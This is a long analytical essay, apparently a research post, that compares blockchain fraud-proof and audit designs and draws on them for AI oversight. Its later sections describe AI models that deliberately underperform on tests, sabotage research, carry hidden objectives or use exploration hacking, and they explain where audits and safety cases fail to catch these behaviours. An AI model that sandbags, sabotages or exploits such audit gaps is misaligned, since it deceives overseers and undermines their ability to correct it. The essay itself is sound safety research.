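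Letting false claims eliminate each other also lets an attacker post the true result and lose on purpose by defending it badly. To prevent this, newer systems make each claimant use a cryptographic fingerprint to commit in advance to every intermediate state of the computation. The chain rejects any later move that doesn't match the fingerprint, so nobody can misrepresent a true claim and anyone can defend it. Cross-examination serves a similar purpose in debate by holding a debater to what it meant when it made a statement.

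### Fighting every claim at once

Arbitrum's dispute system, BoLD, runs all disputes in parallel, so extra false claims don't slow it down. On Arbitrum One, the challenge window is about 6.4 days and a claim requires a bond of 3,600 ETH, according to Arbitrum's *Chain parameters*. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives the longest dispute as two windows plus two days in which a committee, the Security Council, can intervene, or about 15 days in total. Under Arbitrum's previous system, an attacker with little money could cause indefinite delays, according to a comparison by L2BEAT in Cartesi's *Fraud proofs*.

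The danger in BoLD is that the honest side runs out of money. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that the bonds are meant to make an attacker pay ten times the honest side's marginal costs, so that $100 million could defeat a $1 billion attack. Nehab and colleagues calculate that an attacker with only 6.5 times the defenders' funds could exhaust them. The bonds fit the lower figure better. Disputes narrow through two further levels, which require bonds of 555 and 79 ETH, and each bond is only 6.5 to 7 times as large as the next. (Elsewhere, the FAQ gives 1,110 ETH as the challenge bonds for a full dispute.)

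At a ratio of 6.5, an attacker would have to lose about $650 million to exhaust defenders who had raised $100 million. With just over $16 billion on Arbitrum One, the theft could still be profitable unless the Security Council stopped it. Defenders can pool their money, but they have only 6.4 days to do so.

High bonds also suit large chains better than small ones. Arbitrum's developers recommended that its smaller chain, Nova, keep a list of approved validators. Nova held about $46 million at the time, and bonds high enough to deter attackers would have been a large share of that.

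The honest side gets its bonds back, plus the guaranteed 1% of what the attacker forfeits. The rest goes to the treasury of Arbitrum's governing organization. Arbitrum doesn't repay computing costs, which it estimates at about $2.50 for the heaviest part of a dispute.

Getting the refund can take longer than winning. Once the chain has confirmed the true claim, it still doesn't know which of the smaller bonds honest parties posted along the way. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a second phase in which the parties keep playing to settle this. A simple version, with a new clock for each level, could take 2*TL*, where *T* is the window and *L* the number of levels. BoLD carries the old clocks over instead, which reduces the limit to

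T(L + 1)

With three levels and a 6.4-day window, the limit falls from about 38 days to 26. An honest party that stops participating as soon as the true claim is safe can lose its bond in this phase.

Some rollups settle disputes on another rollup instead of Ethereum. If that rollup's operator goes offline or refuses transactions, each move may have to wait 24 hours, so a 50-move dispute would take 50 days. BoLD therefore lets such rollups keep a single allowance for unexpected delay. With reasonable settings, the operator can cause two 24-hour delays before the waiting time drops sharply, and the allowance refills over several weeks of normal service. In an AI debate, a total limit on thinking time would also be much harder to exploit than a generous deadline for every reply.

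### A bond for every move

Optimism, whose software many rollups use, also runs disputes in parallel but requires a bond for each move. Its *Fault proofs reference* gives the standard settings, which individual chains can change. Each side has 3.5 days on its clock. Bonds start at 0.08 ETH and rise by about 9.5% with each move, reaching 60 ETH at the 73rd. Playing to the end requires about 361 ETH in bonds from one side and 330 ETH from the other.

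Whoever refutes a claim receives the bond behind it, and the system refunds moves that nobody contests. Early moves therefore require little money, and a party pays heavily only if it continues to the end.

A party that has nearly run out of time gets at least three hours for its next move, and more for the two hardest moves. This protects an honest party from losing just because its time ran out. But an attacker that has used up its 3.5 days can still take three hours over each of its roughly 36 moves, adding about four and a half days. The result becomes final 3.5 days after the dispute ends.

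Because both sides post similar bonds, the honest side has little financial advantage. Nehab and colleagues estimate that it needs funds equal to at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose. A later post by Dave's developers, *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, puts the two sides' spending at about equal.

The people running these systems can still overrule the game. Optimism's software lets a guardian choose which type of dispute counts, and new chains start with a type that only approved parties can join. L2BEAT records that one rollup's guardian switched back to this restricted type in September 2026.

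### Treating a missed deadline as one loss

Researchers at Cartesi designed Dave to have the low cost of a knockout tournament with less delay. A referee can't tell whether a silent party is honest and having its messages blocked or dishonest and refusing to move, so an ordinary knockout has to allow for a week of censorship in every match.

Dave allows for only eight hours of blocked messages and counts a missed deadline as one loss. It eliminates a claim only at its 21st loss, because an attacker that can block messages for a week in total can't make an honest claim lose 21 times this way. Claims play in groups of four in each 18-hour round, and a claim takes a loss unless it wins all three of its matches.

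Dave also groups claims with similar numbers of losses. Otherwise, an attacker could sacrifice half of its claims to keep the other half free of losses, and repeat this for months.

The longest dispute takes about 22 days with 16 claims, 35 with a million, and 43 with four billion. The honest side's spending grows just as slowly. If a match costs at most 0.05 ETH, three matches per round over 47 rounds cost at most about 7 ETH. The attacker has to post a 3 ETH bond for each of its million claims and loses 3 million ETH.

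The table compares the three systems when an attacker burns 1 million ETH, using the estimates by Dave's developers for the honest side's spending.

| | BoLD | Optimism's game | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond for a claim | 3,600 ETH | 0.08 ETH | 3 ETH |
| Bonds for later moves | 555 and 79 ETH | Up to 60 ETH each | None |
| Longest dispute | About 15 days | 7 days on the clocks, plus extensions | About 5 weeks |
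| Honest side's spending, before refunds | 150,000 ETH | 510,000 to 1,000,000 ETH | 7 ETH |
| Who gets the loser's bond | Mostly the treasury | Whoever refuted the claim | The honest side |

The developers' post gives Dave's delay as three weeks, but that figure applies only to a proposed variant with shorter rounds, whose worst case they have conjectured but not proved. Under the standard rules, the delay would be about five weeks, or seven if the attacker also used its full week of censorship. Even so, Dave seems the better choice when the main fear is theft, while BoLD is better when users can't wait and the defenders are rich.

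Dave's predecessor, PRT, is an ordinary knockout tournament that would take about 20 weeks to finish under the same attack. Cartesi runs PRT publicly on a rollup holding money that anyone who breaks the system can take. L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* dates the current version to November 2025. In *Goodbye 2025*, Cartesi reports that it found and fixed a flaw, added bonds to deter frivolous disputes and put up a live display of any disputes in progress.

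An honest claimant can also face more challengers than it can post bonds for at once. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the claimant's winnings from each round of disputes fund the next. It might face one challenger, then two, then four, collecting its rewards from each round before posting the next bonds. Ten rounds are enough for 1,023 challengers, and the amount of its own money the claimant needs stays constant. A developer could similarly help an AI claimant that faces many spurious objections by adding to its token budget each time it defeats one.

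### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these systems rely on a judge that never errs, so a true claim can lose only if its defender runs out of time or money. If an AI judge errs 10% of the time, a true claim wins four knockout matches in a row only 66% of the time, and 20 in a row 12% of the time. A true claim that faces ten false claims at once must still win all ten disputes, which happens 35% of the time.

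Dave's forgiving rule would help here, although its designers meant it to counter censorship. If it took three losses to eliminate a claim, a true one would survive ten matches 93% of the time. False claims would also last longer, so the developer would accept more delay in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### Paying to keep an opponent's moves out

An attacker doesn't need to control half of Ethereum's stake to censor an opponent. It can bribe the people who assemble blocks. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, treat this as a series of auctions. In each block, the defender offers a fee to get its next move included, and the attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. The winner pays its bid. With *T* blocks in the window, *N* moves to make and a defender's budget of *D*, the attacker can be sure of winning only if its budget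 is at least

D × (T − N + 1)/N

The defender's best plan is to offer an equal share of its budget, *D*/*N*, every time. The defender needs to succeed in only *N* blocks, while the attacker has to match the offer in nearly all the others.

Arbitrum One's window contains 45,818 blocks. If the honest side has 35 moves to make, an attacker needs about 1,308 times the honest side's budget to censor those moves. A defender prepared to spend $12 million on fees could make censorship cost as much as the $16 billion the chain holds. With a one-day window of 7,200 blocks, the ratio would fall to about 205, and the defender would need $78 million.

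Some features of Ethereum make bribery more expensive than this. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of those who assemble blocks choose transactions only by fee, taking the highest. To keep a move out of such a block, the attacker has to fill the block with its own transactions. If the move takes up 1% of the block, that costs 99 times the defender's fee. Ethereum's developers are also considering a rule that would let several people add transactions to a block's list. With n such people to bribe, the attacker would need nearly n times the budget.

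Bribery alone therefore seems a weak reason for a full week, at least on a chain whose defenders can raise tens of millions of dollars. The majority attack is still the stronger reason, since defenders cannot overcome it by paying a higher fee.

The auction model also suggests how to protect an AI challenger from a claimant that can flood the judge with messages. The developer should give the challenger many chances to be heard and require it to use only a few.

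### Proving every result

A validity proof removes the need for a dispute. The claimant attaches a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation correctly, and the chain checks the proof using little computation. Posting false claims under a million names achieves nothing, because none of the claims comes with a valid proof.

The claimant must do this extra work for every result. In 2024, Nehab and colleagues wrote that it would take a supercomputer to prove a computation that an ordinary laptop could run comfortably. Proving has since become practical enough to sell as a service. Succinct offers to prove every transaction for rollups that use Optimism's software, and names Mantle and Phala among its users.

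Succinct also offers a version that produces a proof only when there is a dispute. If one result in 1,000 is disputed, this takes a thousandth of the proving needed to prove every result. But an attacker can raise the share of disputed results by posting more false claims. Cartesi, which promotes a rival system, concludes that proof-on-dispute designs are vulnerable to Sybil attacks and to attacks that exhaust the defenders. Dave uses even less proving because the parties first narrow their dispute to a short stretch of the computation, and only that stretch needs a proof.

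Base kept a challenge window even with proofs. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, a later upgrade cut the wait from seven days to five for a result with only one kind of proof. Firms that pay withdrawing users immediately and collect the money later bear part of that wait, and Base expects the shorter window to lower their fees.

It makes sense to keep a window for objections because the proving software can be wrong. In December 2025, L2BEAT recorded a bug in the proof system of the rollup that later returned to restricted disputes, and somebody had to settle one result by hand. A coding agent's proof would have a similar weakness. It could show that a program meets its written specification, but if the specification left out something the customer needed, somebody would have to notice and object in time.

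## Checking at random instead of waiting for a challenge

A window for objections helps only if somebody checks the claim before the window closes. An overseer that can't count on this can audit some claims itself, choosing them at random so that the claimant can't predict which ones. Audits don't depend on a challenger finding the work profitable, and nobody can use them to stall. But the overseer pays for every audit, including those that find nothing, so it needs to know how few are enough.

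### How often to check

Suppose a false claim is worth *g* to the claimant if it passes and costs the claimant *F* if the overseer catches it. The overseer audits a share *a* of all claims, and an audit of a false claim finds the error with probability *d*. A false claim then earns, on average,

(1 − ad)g − adF

Staying honest earns zero, so a false claim no longer pays once

ad ≥ g/(g + F)

The overseer has to catch 10% of false claims if the penalty is nine times the gain, and half of them if the two are equal. The table gives the share of claims to audit. Its last column is for a claimant that keeps its gain even when caught, as a seller does if customers pay in advance. The condition is then adF ≥ g.

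| Penalty | Audits find every error | Audits find half of errors | Audits find half, and the claimant keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9g | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| 3g | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| g | 50% | 100% | Impossible |

In Mamageishvili and Felten's rollup model, a paid checker examines the same share of claims, g/(g + F), and has no reason to check more. An overseer can commit to auditing slightly more often than that, and keep doing so even when the audits find nothing. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the hospital commits to its audit plan in this way and does better than if it and the employee chose at the same time. The researchers add that an audit plan, like a good cipher, should still work when everybody knows it.

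Deterrence works only on a claimant that can reduce its errors. If the coding agent makes false claims only by accident, auditing one claim in ten catches five of the 50 false claims in every 1,000 and misses the other 45. The prospect of an audit might still make the agent more careful, but in the earlier example of careful and careless work, the overseer would have to catch half of all errors to make care worthwhile.

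A full audit of a claim takes 11,000 units, so auditing a tenth of claims at random takes an average of 1,100 units per claim, and auditing half takes 5,500. When errors are hard to find, having the agent write everything out for a challenger takes 2,000 units per claim. Random audits use less than that only if the penalty is large compared with the gain.

### Why audits are expensive in training

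A developer can't make the penalty arbitrarily large if rewards stay within a fixed range. Suppose a model scores 1 for a claim that passes, 0 for a false claim that the overseer catches, and *h* for admitting that it couldn't solve the problem. Bluffing gains the model 1 − *h* if it isn't caught and loses it *h* if it is, so the overseer has to catch a share 1 − *h* of false claims to remove the incentive to bluff. That share is half when *h* is 0.5. Raising *h* to 0.9 reduces it to 10%, but solving a problem then scores only 0.1 more than giving up, so the model has little reason to attempt hard ones.

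The developer could instead push the reward for a caught false claim far below zero. But a large, rare penalty makes the rewards the model learns from very noisy. Suppose a false claim earns 1 if it isn't audited, and the developer audits just often enough that false claims lose 0.2 on average. With a penalty of 1, this takes a 60% audit rate, and the average loss reaches two standard errors after about 96 false claims, 58 of them audited. With a penalty of 9, a 12% audit rate is enough, but the loss takes about 1,060 false claims, 127 of them audited, to become equally clear. The harsher penalty therefore requires fewer audits per claim but more audits in total before the loss is clear enough for the model to learn from.

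### When checking and punishing are both costly

Economists have studied the cost of checking since Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification. A lender finances a business, only the borrower sees what the business earns, and the lender can pay to inspect the books. If the lender has to fix in advance exactly when it will inspect, the best contract is an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender inspects only when the borrower says it can't pay, then takes whatever it finds. The lender doesn't need to inspect a borrower that pays in full, because the borrower would owe the same amount whatever it had earned.

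Townsend also showed that random inspections can do better. Suppose the business earns either 200 or nothing, and the borrower owes 120. A successful borrower keeps 80 if it pays. If it claims to have earned nothing, it keeps all 200 unless the lender inspects, and then it loses everything. The lender needs to inspect only 60% of such reports to remove the average gain from lying.

For AI oversight, this suggests concentrating audits on reports that excuse the claimant from something. Examples include a coding agent's statement that a bug can't be fixed, and a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities if the score lets a developer release the model with fewer safeguards.

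In Blocki and colleagues' model, the auditor also loses something by punishing. Suppose an employee would gain 8 from reading a celebrity's medical record and 4 from reading a neighbor's, but nothing if the hospital inspects that record, and the hospital can inspect only one. If it inspects the celebrity's record two-thirds of the time, the employee gains about 2.7 on average from reading either. With a fine of 5.7, the hospital can inspect the celebrity's record 59% of the time and reduce the average gain from either record to zero. If each unit of the fine reduces the hospital's productivity by half a unit, the hospital loses about 2.8 even if nobody snoops, so the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that.

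With many records, the best combination of fine and inspection probabilities is hard to compute because the fine and the probabilities are multiplied together. The hospital can't reliably find the best fine by trial and error, since results may worsen and then improve again as the fine rises. Blocki and colleagues' main result is a method that gets as close to the best policy as the hospital wants, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of records. Under the best policy, the hospital either doesn't inspect a record or makes it exactly as tempting as the one the employee would choose.

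*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, allows several inspectors and a different fine for each record. Noisy or partial checks are harder to handle, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists them as an open problem for its own audit policies. Such checks matter a lot for AI because a judge reading a 1,000-step argument will probably miss some errors.

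### Penalties that hit honest operators

Some services that sell answers from AI models already use random audits to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper model. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, August 2026) simulates providers that post a bond and lose part of it whenever an audit shows that they cheated. The provider collects its fee before any audit, so it keeps the money it saved by cheating.

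Taking only part of the bond after a failed audit makes the next penalty smaller. Suppose a provider has a bond of 1,000, the system audits 1% of queries, and each failure costs the provider 20% of its remaining bond. A provider that cheats then loses 2 per query on average. If cheating also saves it 2 per query, it breaks even at first. After one failed audit, the bond is 800 and the expected loss is 1.6. After two, the expected loss is 1.28, while the saving is still 2.

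Shang and colleagues report that cheating would raise profits by 1.5% to 8% at three existing services. That seems too strong because it assumes bonds so small that the first expected penalty only just equals the saving. They put real operators' bonds at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee for a query. If 1% of queries were audited and a cheat forfeited 20% of the bond when caught, cheating would lose at least two fees per query on average and save at most 0.4 of a fee. By their formula, cheating would then lose money for providers as patient as those they consider.

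Their simulations of small bonds are more convincing. When 20% of queries were audited and each failed audit took half the bond, every cheating strategy they tried earned 4% to 12% more than honesty. When a single failure took the whole bond, the cheating strategies they tried earned 84% to 87% less than honesty.

Taking the whole bond is also the harshest rule for honest providers, which can fail an audit because of the rounding differences that TAO must allow for. Shang and colleagues say this is why real systems take only part of the bond, but their simulations assume that audits are always correct. Suppose one audit in 1,000 wrongly fails an honest provider. Over 100,000 queries with a 1% audit rate, the provider would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and so of losing its whole bond under the harshest rule. Under the 20% rule, it would lose about 18% of its bond on average.

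A better approach is to vary the audit rate. Shang and colleagues propose auditing a provider more often after suspicious signs, such as unusual response times or answers that differ from other providers'. In one setting, this reduced the audit rate needed for a provider with a clean record from 37% to 14.5%. They also propose taking a larger share of the bond from providers with a bad record, and keeping the bond locked for a time after a provider leaves.

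*EigenAI* separates checking from punishing. In a "light audit," a small random group of verifiers reruns a query, but a mismatch alone does not penalize the provider. For that, somebody must file a full challenge, in which a larger committee reruns the query and can take the bond. A false alarm therefore harms the provider only if the second check also gets it wrong, but light audits deter cheating only if somebody follows up on mismatches.

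### Searching a model for hidden behavior

Rerunning a query can show whether the provider used the promised model, but not whether that model has a hidden aim. To test whether auditors could find such an aim, AI researchers use the other kind of auditing game, in which one team trains a behavior into a model and another team looks for it.

Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing anything about its hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that several teams found the objective, but the team without the training data failed.

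People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic built so that the game could be repeated. A single agent solved the March game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, about what four independent attempts would achieve. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the additional agents probably repeated many of the same mistakes.

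In the UK AI Security Institute's game in December 2025, three or four auditors had to find out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two were. The auditors first had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal workings but not train them. They classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not deliberately underperforming. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing at random would give two and a half correct on average.

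Training was more useful for restoring a model's performance than for detecting whether it had been holding back. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single correct example from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance on that test. But it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been holding back, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A developer could still use such training to get an accurate score without first deciding whether the model was holding back. This is harder for open-ended work, where nobody may be able to write the correct example.

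A month later, one auditor at Anthropic classified five models correctly in two hours. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and the auditor read the most suspicious ones. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but it lost that evidence when it summarized and averaged across thousands of conversations.

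The most systematic results come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tested an investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to about 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models, but the tool helped much less on others, depending on how the researchers had trained them. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but a single success rate would still be hard to apply to a new model because results differ so much between groups.

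### What a clean search proves

When the coding agent makes many separate claims, an overseer can calculate how strongly clean audits suggest a low error rate. If the agent were wrong 5% of the time, 59 random audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, assuming audits never miss one. If they find none, the error rate is probably below 5%.

The number of random audits needed to catch errors depends on the error rate and the quality of the checks, and hardly at all on the number of claims. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing AI services, gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of queries, where a check detects only 1% of the cheating. About 3,000 audits would catch this provider with 95% probability, even if it answered billions of queries a day. But the same number of audits would almost certainly miss a provider that cheated on one query in a million.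 Random audits are therefore unlikely to catch a claimant that is dishonest only once, when it has a lot to gain.

An overseer checking for a hidden aim has only one model to examine, and how much a clean result reassures depends on how likely the search was to find that aim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behavior, and that the search would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 4.5%. With a 35.5% success rate, the remaining chance is 6.7%.

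These success rates come from behaviors that researchers planted, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. In the first phase of the UK game, the auditors thought only one model was safe to deploy, and it was one of the two that were underperforming. A clean result from that search would have been misleading, but two underperforming models are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

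Who should lose after a clean search depends on what the model could do. Suppose a safe model provides a benefit *B* and a dangerous one does harm *H*. At a 10% risk, the model is worth using only if *H* is less than nine times *B*. At 4.5%, the limit rises to about 21 times *B*. A clean search might therefore be enough to release a writing assistant, but hardly enough to release an agent that controls a company's computers.

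For the more dangerous uses, the developer should have the burden of producing evidence, because it has much better access to that evidence. In the March 2025 game, the team without training data failed. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. An outside auditor that had to prove danger would often lose for lack of access, whether or not the model was safe.

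### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case puts this burden on the developer. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer can't use the system there without a convincing one. The developer might argue that the system is incapable of serious harm, or that safeguards would contain it even if it tried. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* instead tries to show that training has made the system honest.

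The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the developer resets the data center. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
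2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors it would take to do serious damage. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and at most 1% of them are bad, it can take about ten bad actions. The developer must then show that successful sabotage would take clearly more than ten. The researchers assume that the agent coordinates its errors as harmfully as it can, because nobody knows which errors the judge will miss. They also require the setting to stop separate runs from working together, since ten bad actions in each of 100 runs would add up to 1,000.

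Critics can challenge the safety case by raising "defeaters," possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. For instance, the agent might exploit a bias that human judges share, or a long series of slightly misleading papers might do harm that isn't visible in any single paper. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why it doesn't matter. This is much like a debate in which the challenger only needs to raise a plausible doubt, so the reviewer has to be able to dismiss spurious defeaters, or no safety case would ever succeed.

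The researchers don't supply two pieces of evidence that their argument requires. One should show that small errors in judgment won't overturn the agent's answers. Prover-estimator debate also requires this stability. The other should show that the main threat to training is "exploration hacking," in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them. Ruling it out would require a further guarantee that nobody yet knows how to provide. The researchers conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques."

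Exploration hacking is a form of deliberate underperformance, which the UK auditors could not reliably detect. Random audits of the agent's answers wouldn't reliably detect it either, because a model that holds back its best arguments may never say anything false. A strict reviewer would therefore have to reject the case today, even if the agent were honest.

Audits can still support a narrower safety case if the developer also measures how often they succeed. Anthropic did this in January 2026. It had cited its audits as evidence that its current models were unlikely to sabotage its work, and Treutlein and colleagues then tested similar audits on known saboteurs. Like the planted errors in Truebit, this shows whether the people checking would notice a real problem. The result supports the claim that Anthropic would notice a model that made no effort to hide its sabotage. To support the same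 claim about a model that did hide it, the company would need to repeat the test with saboteurs trained to avoid detection.
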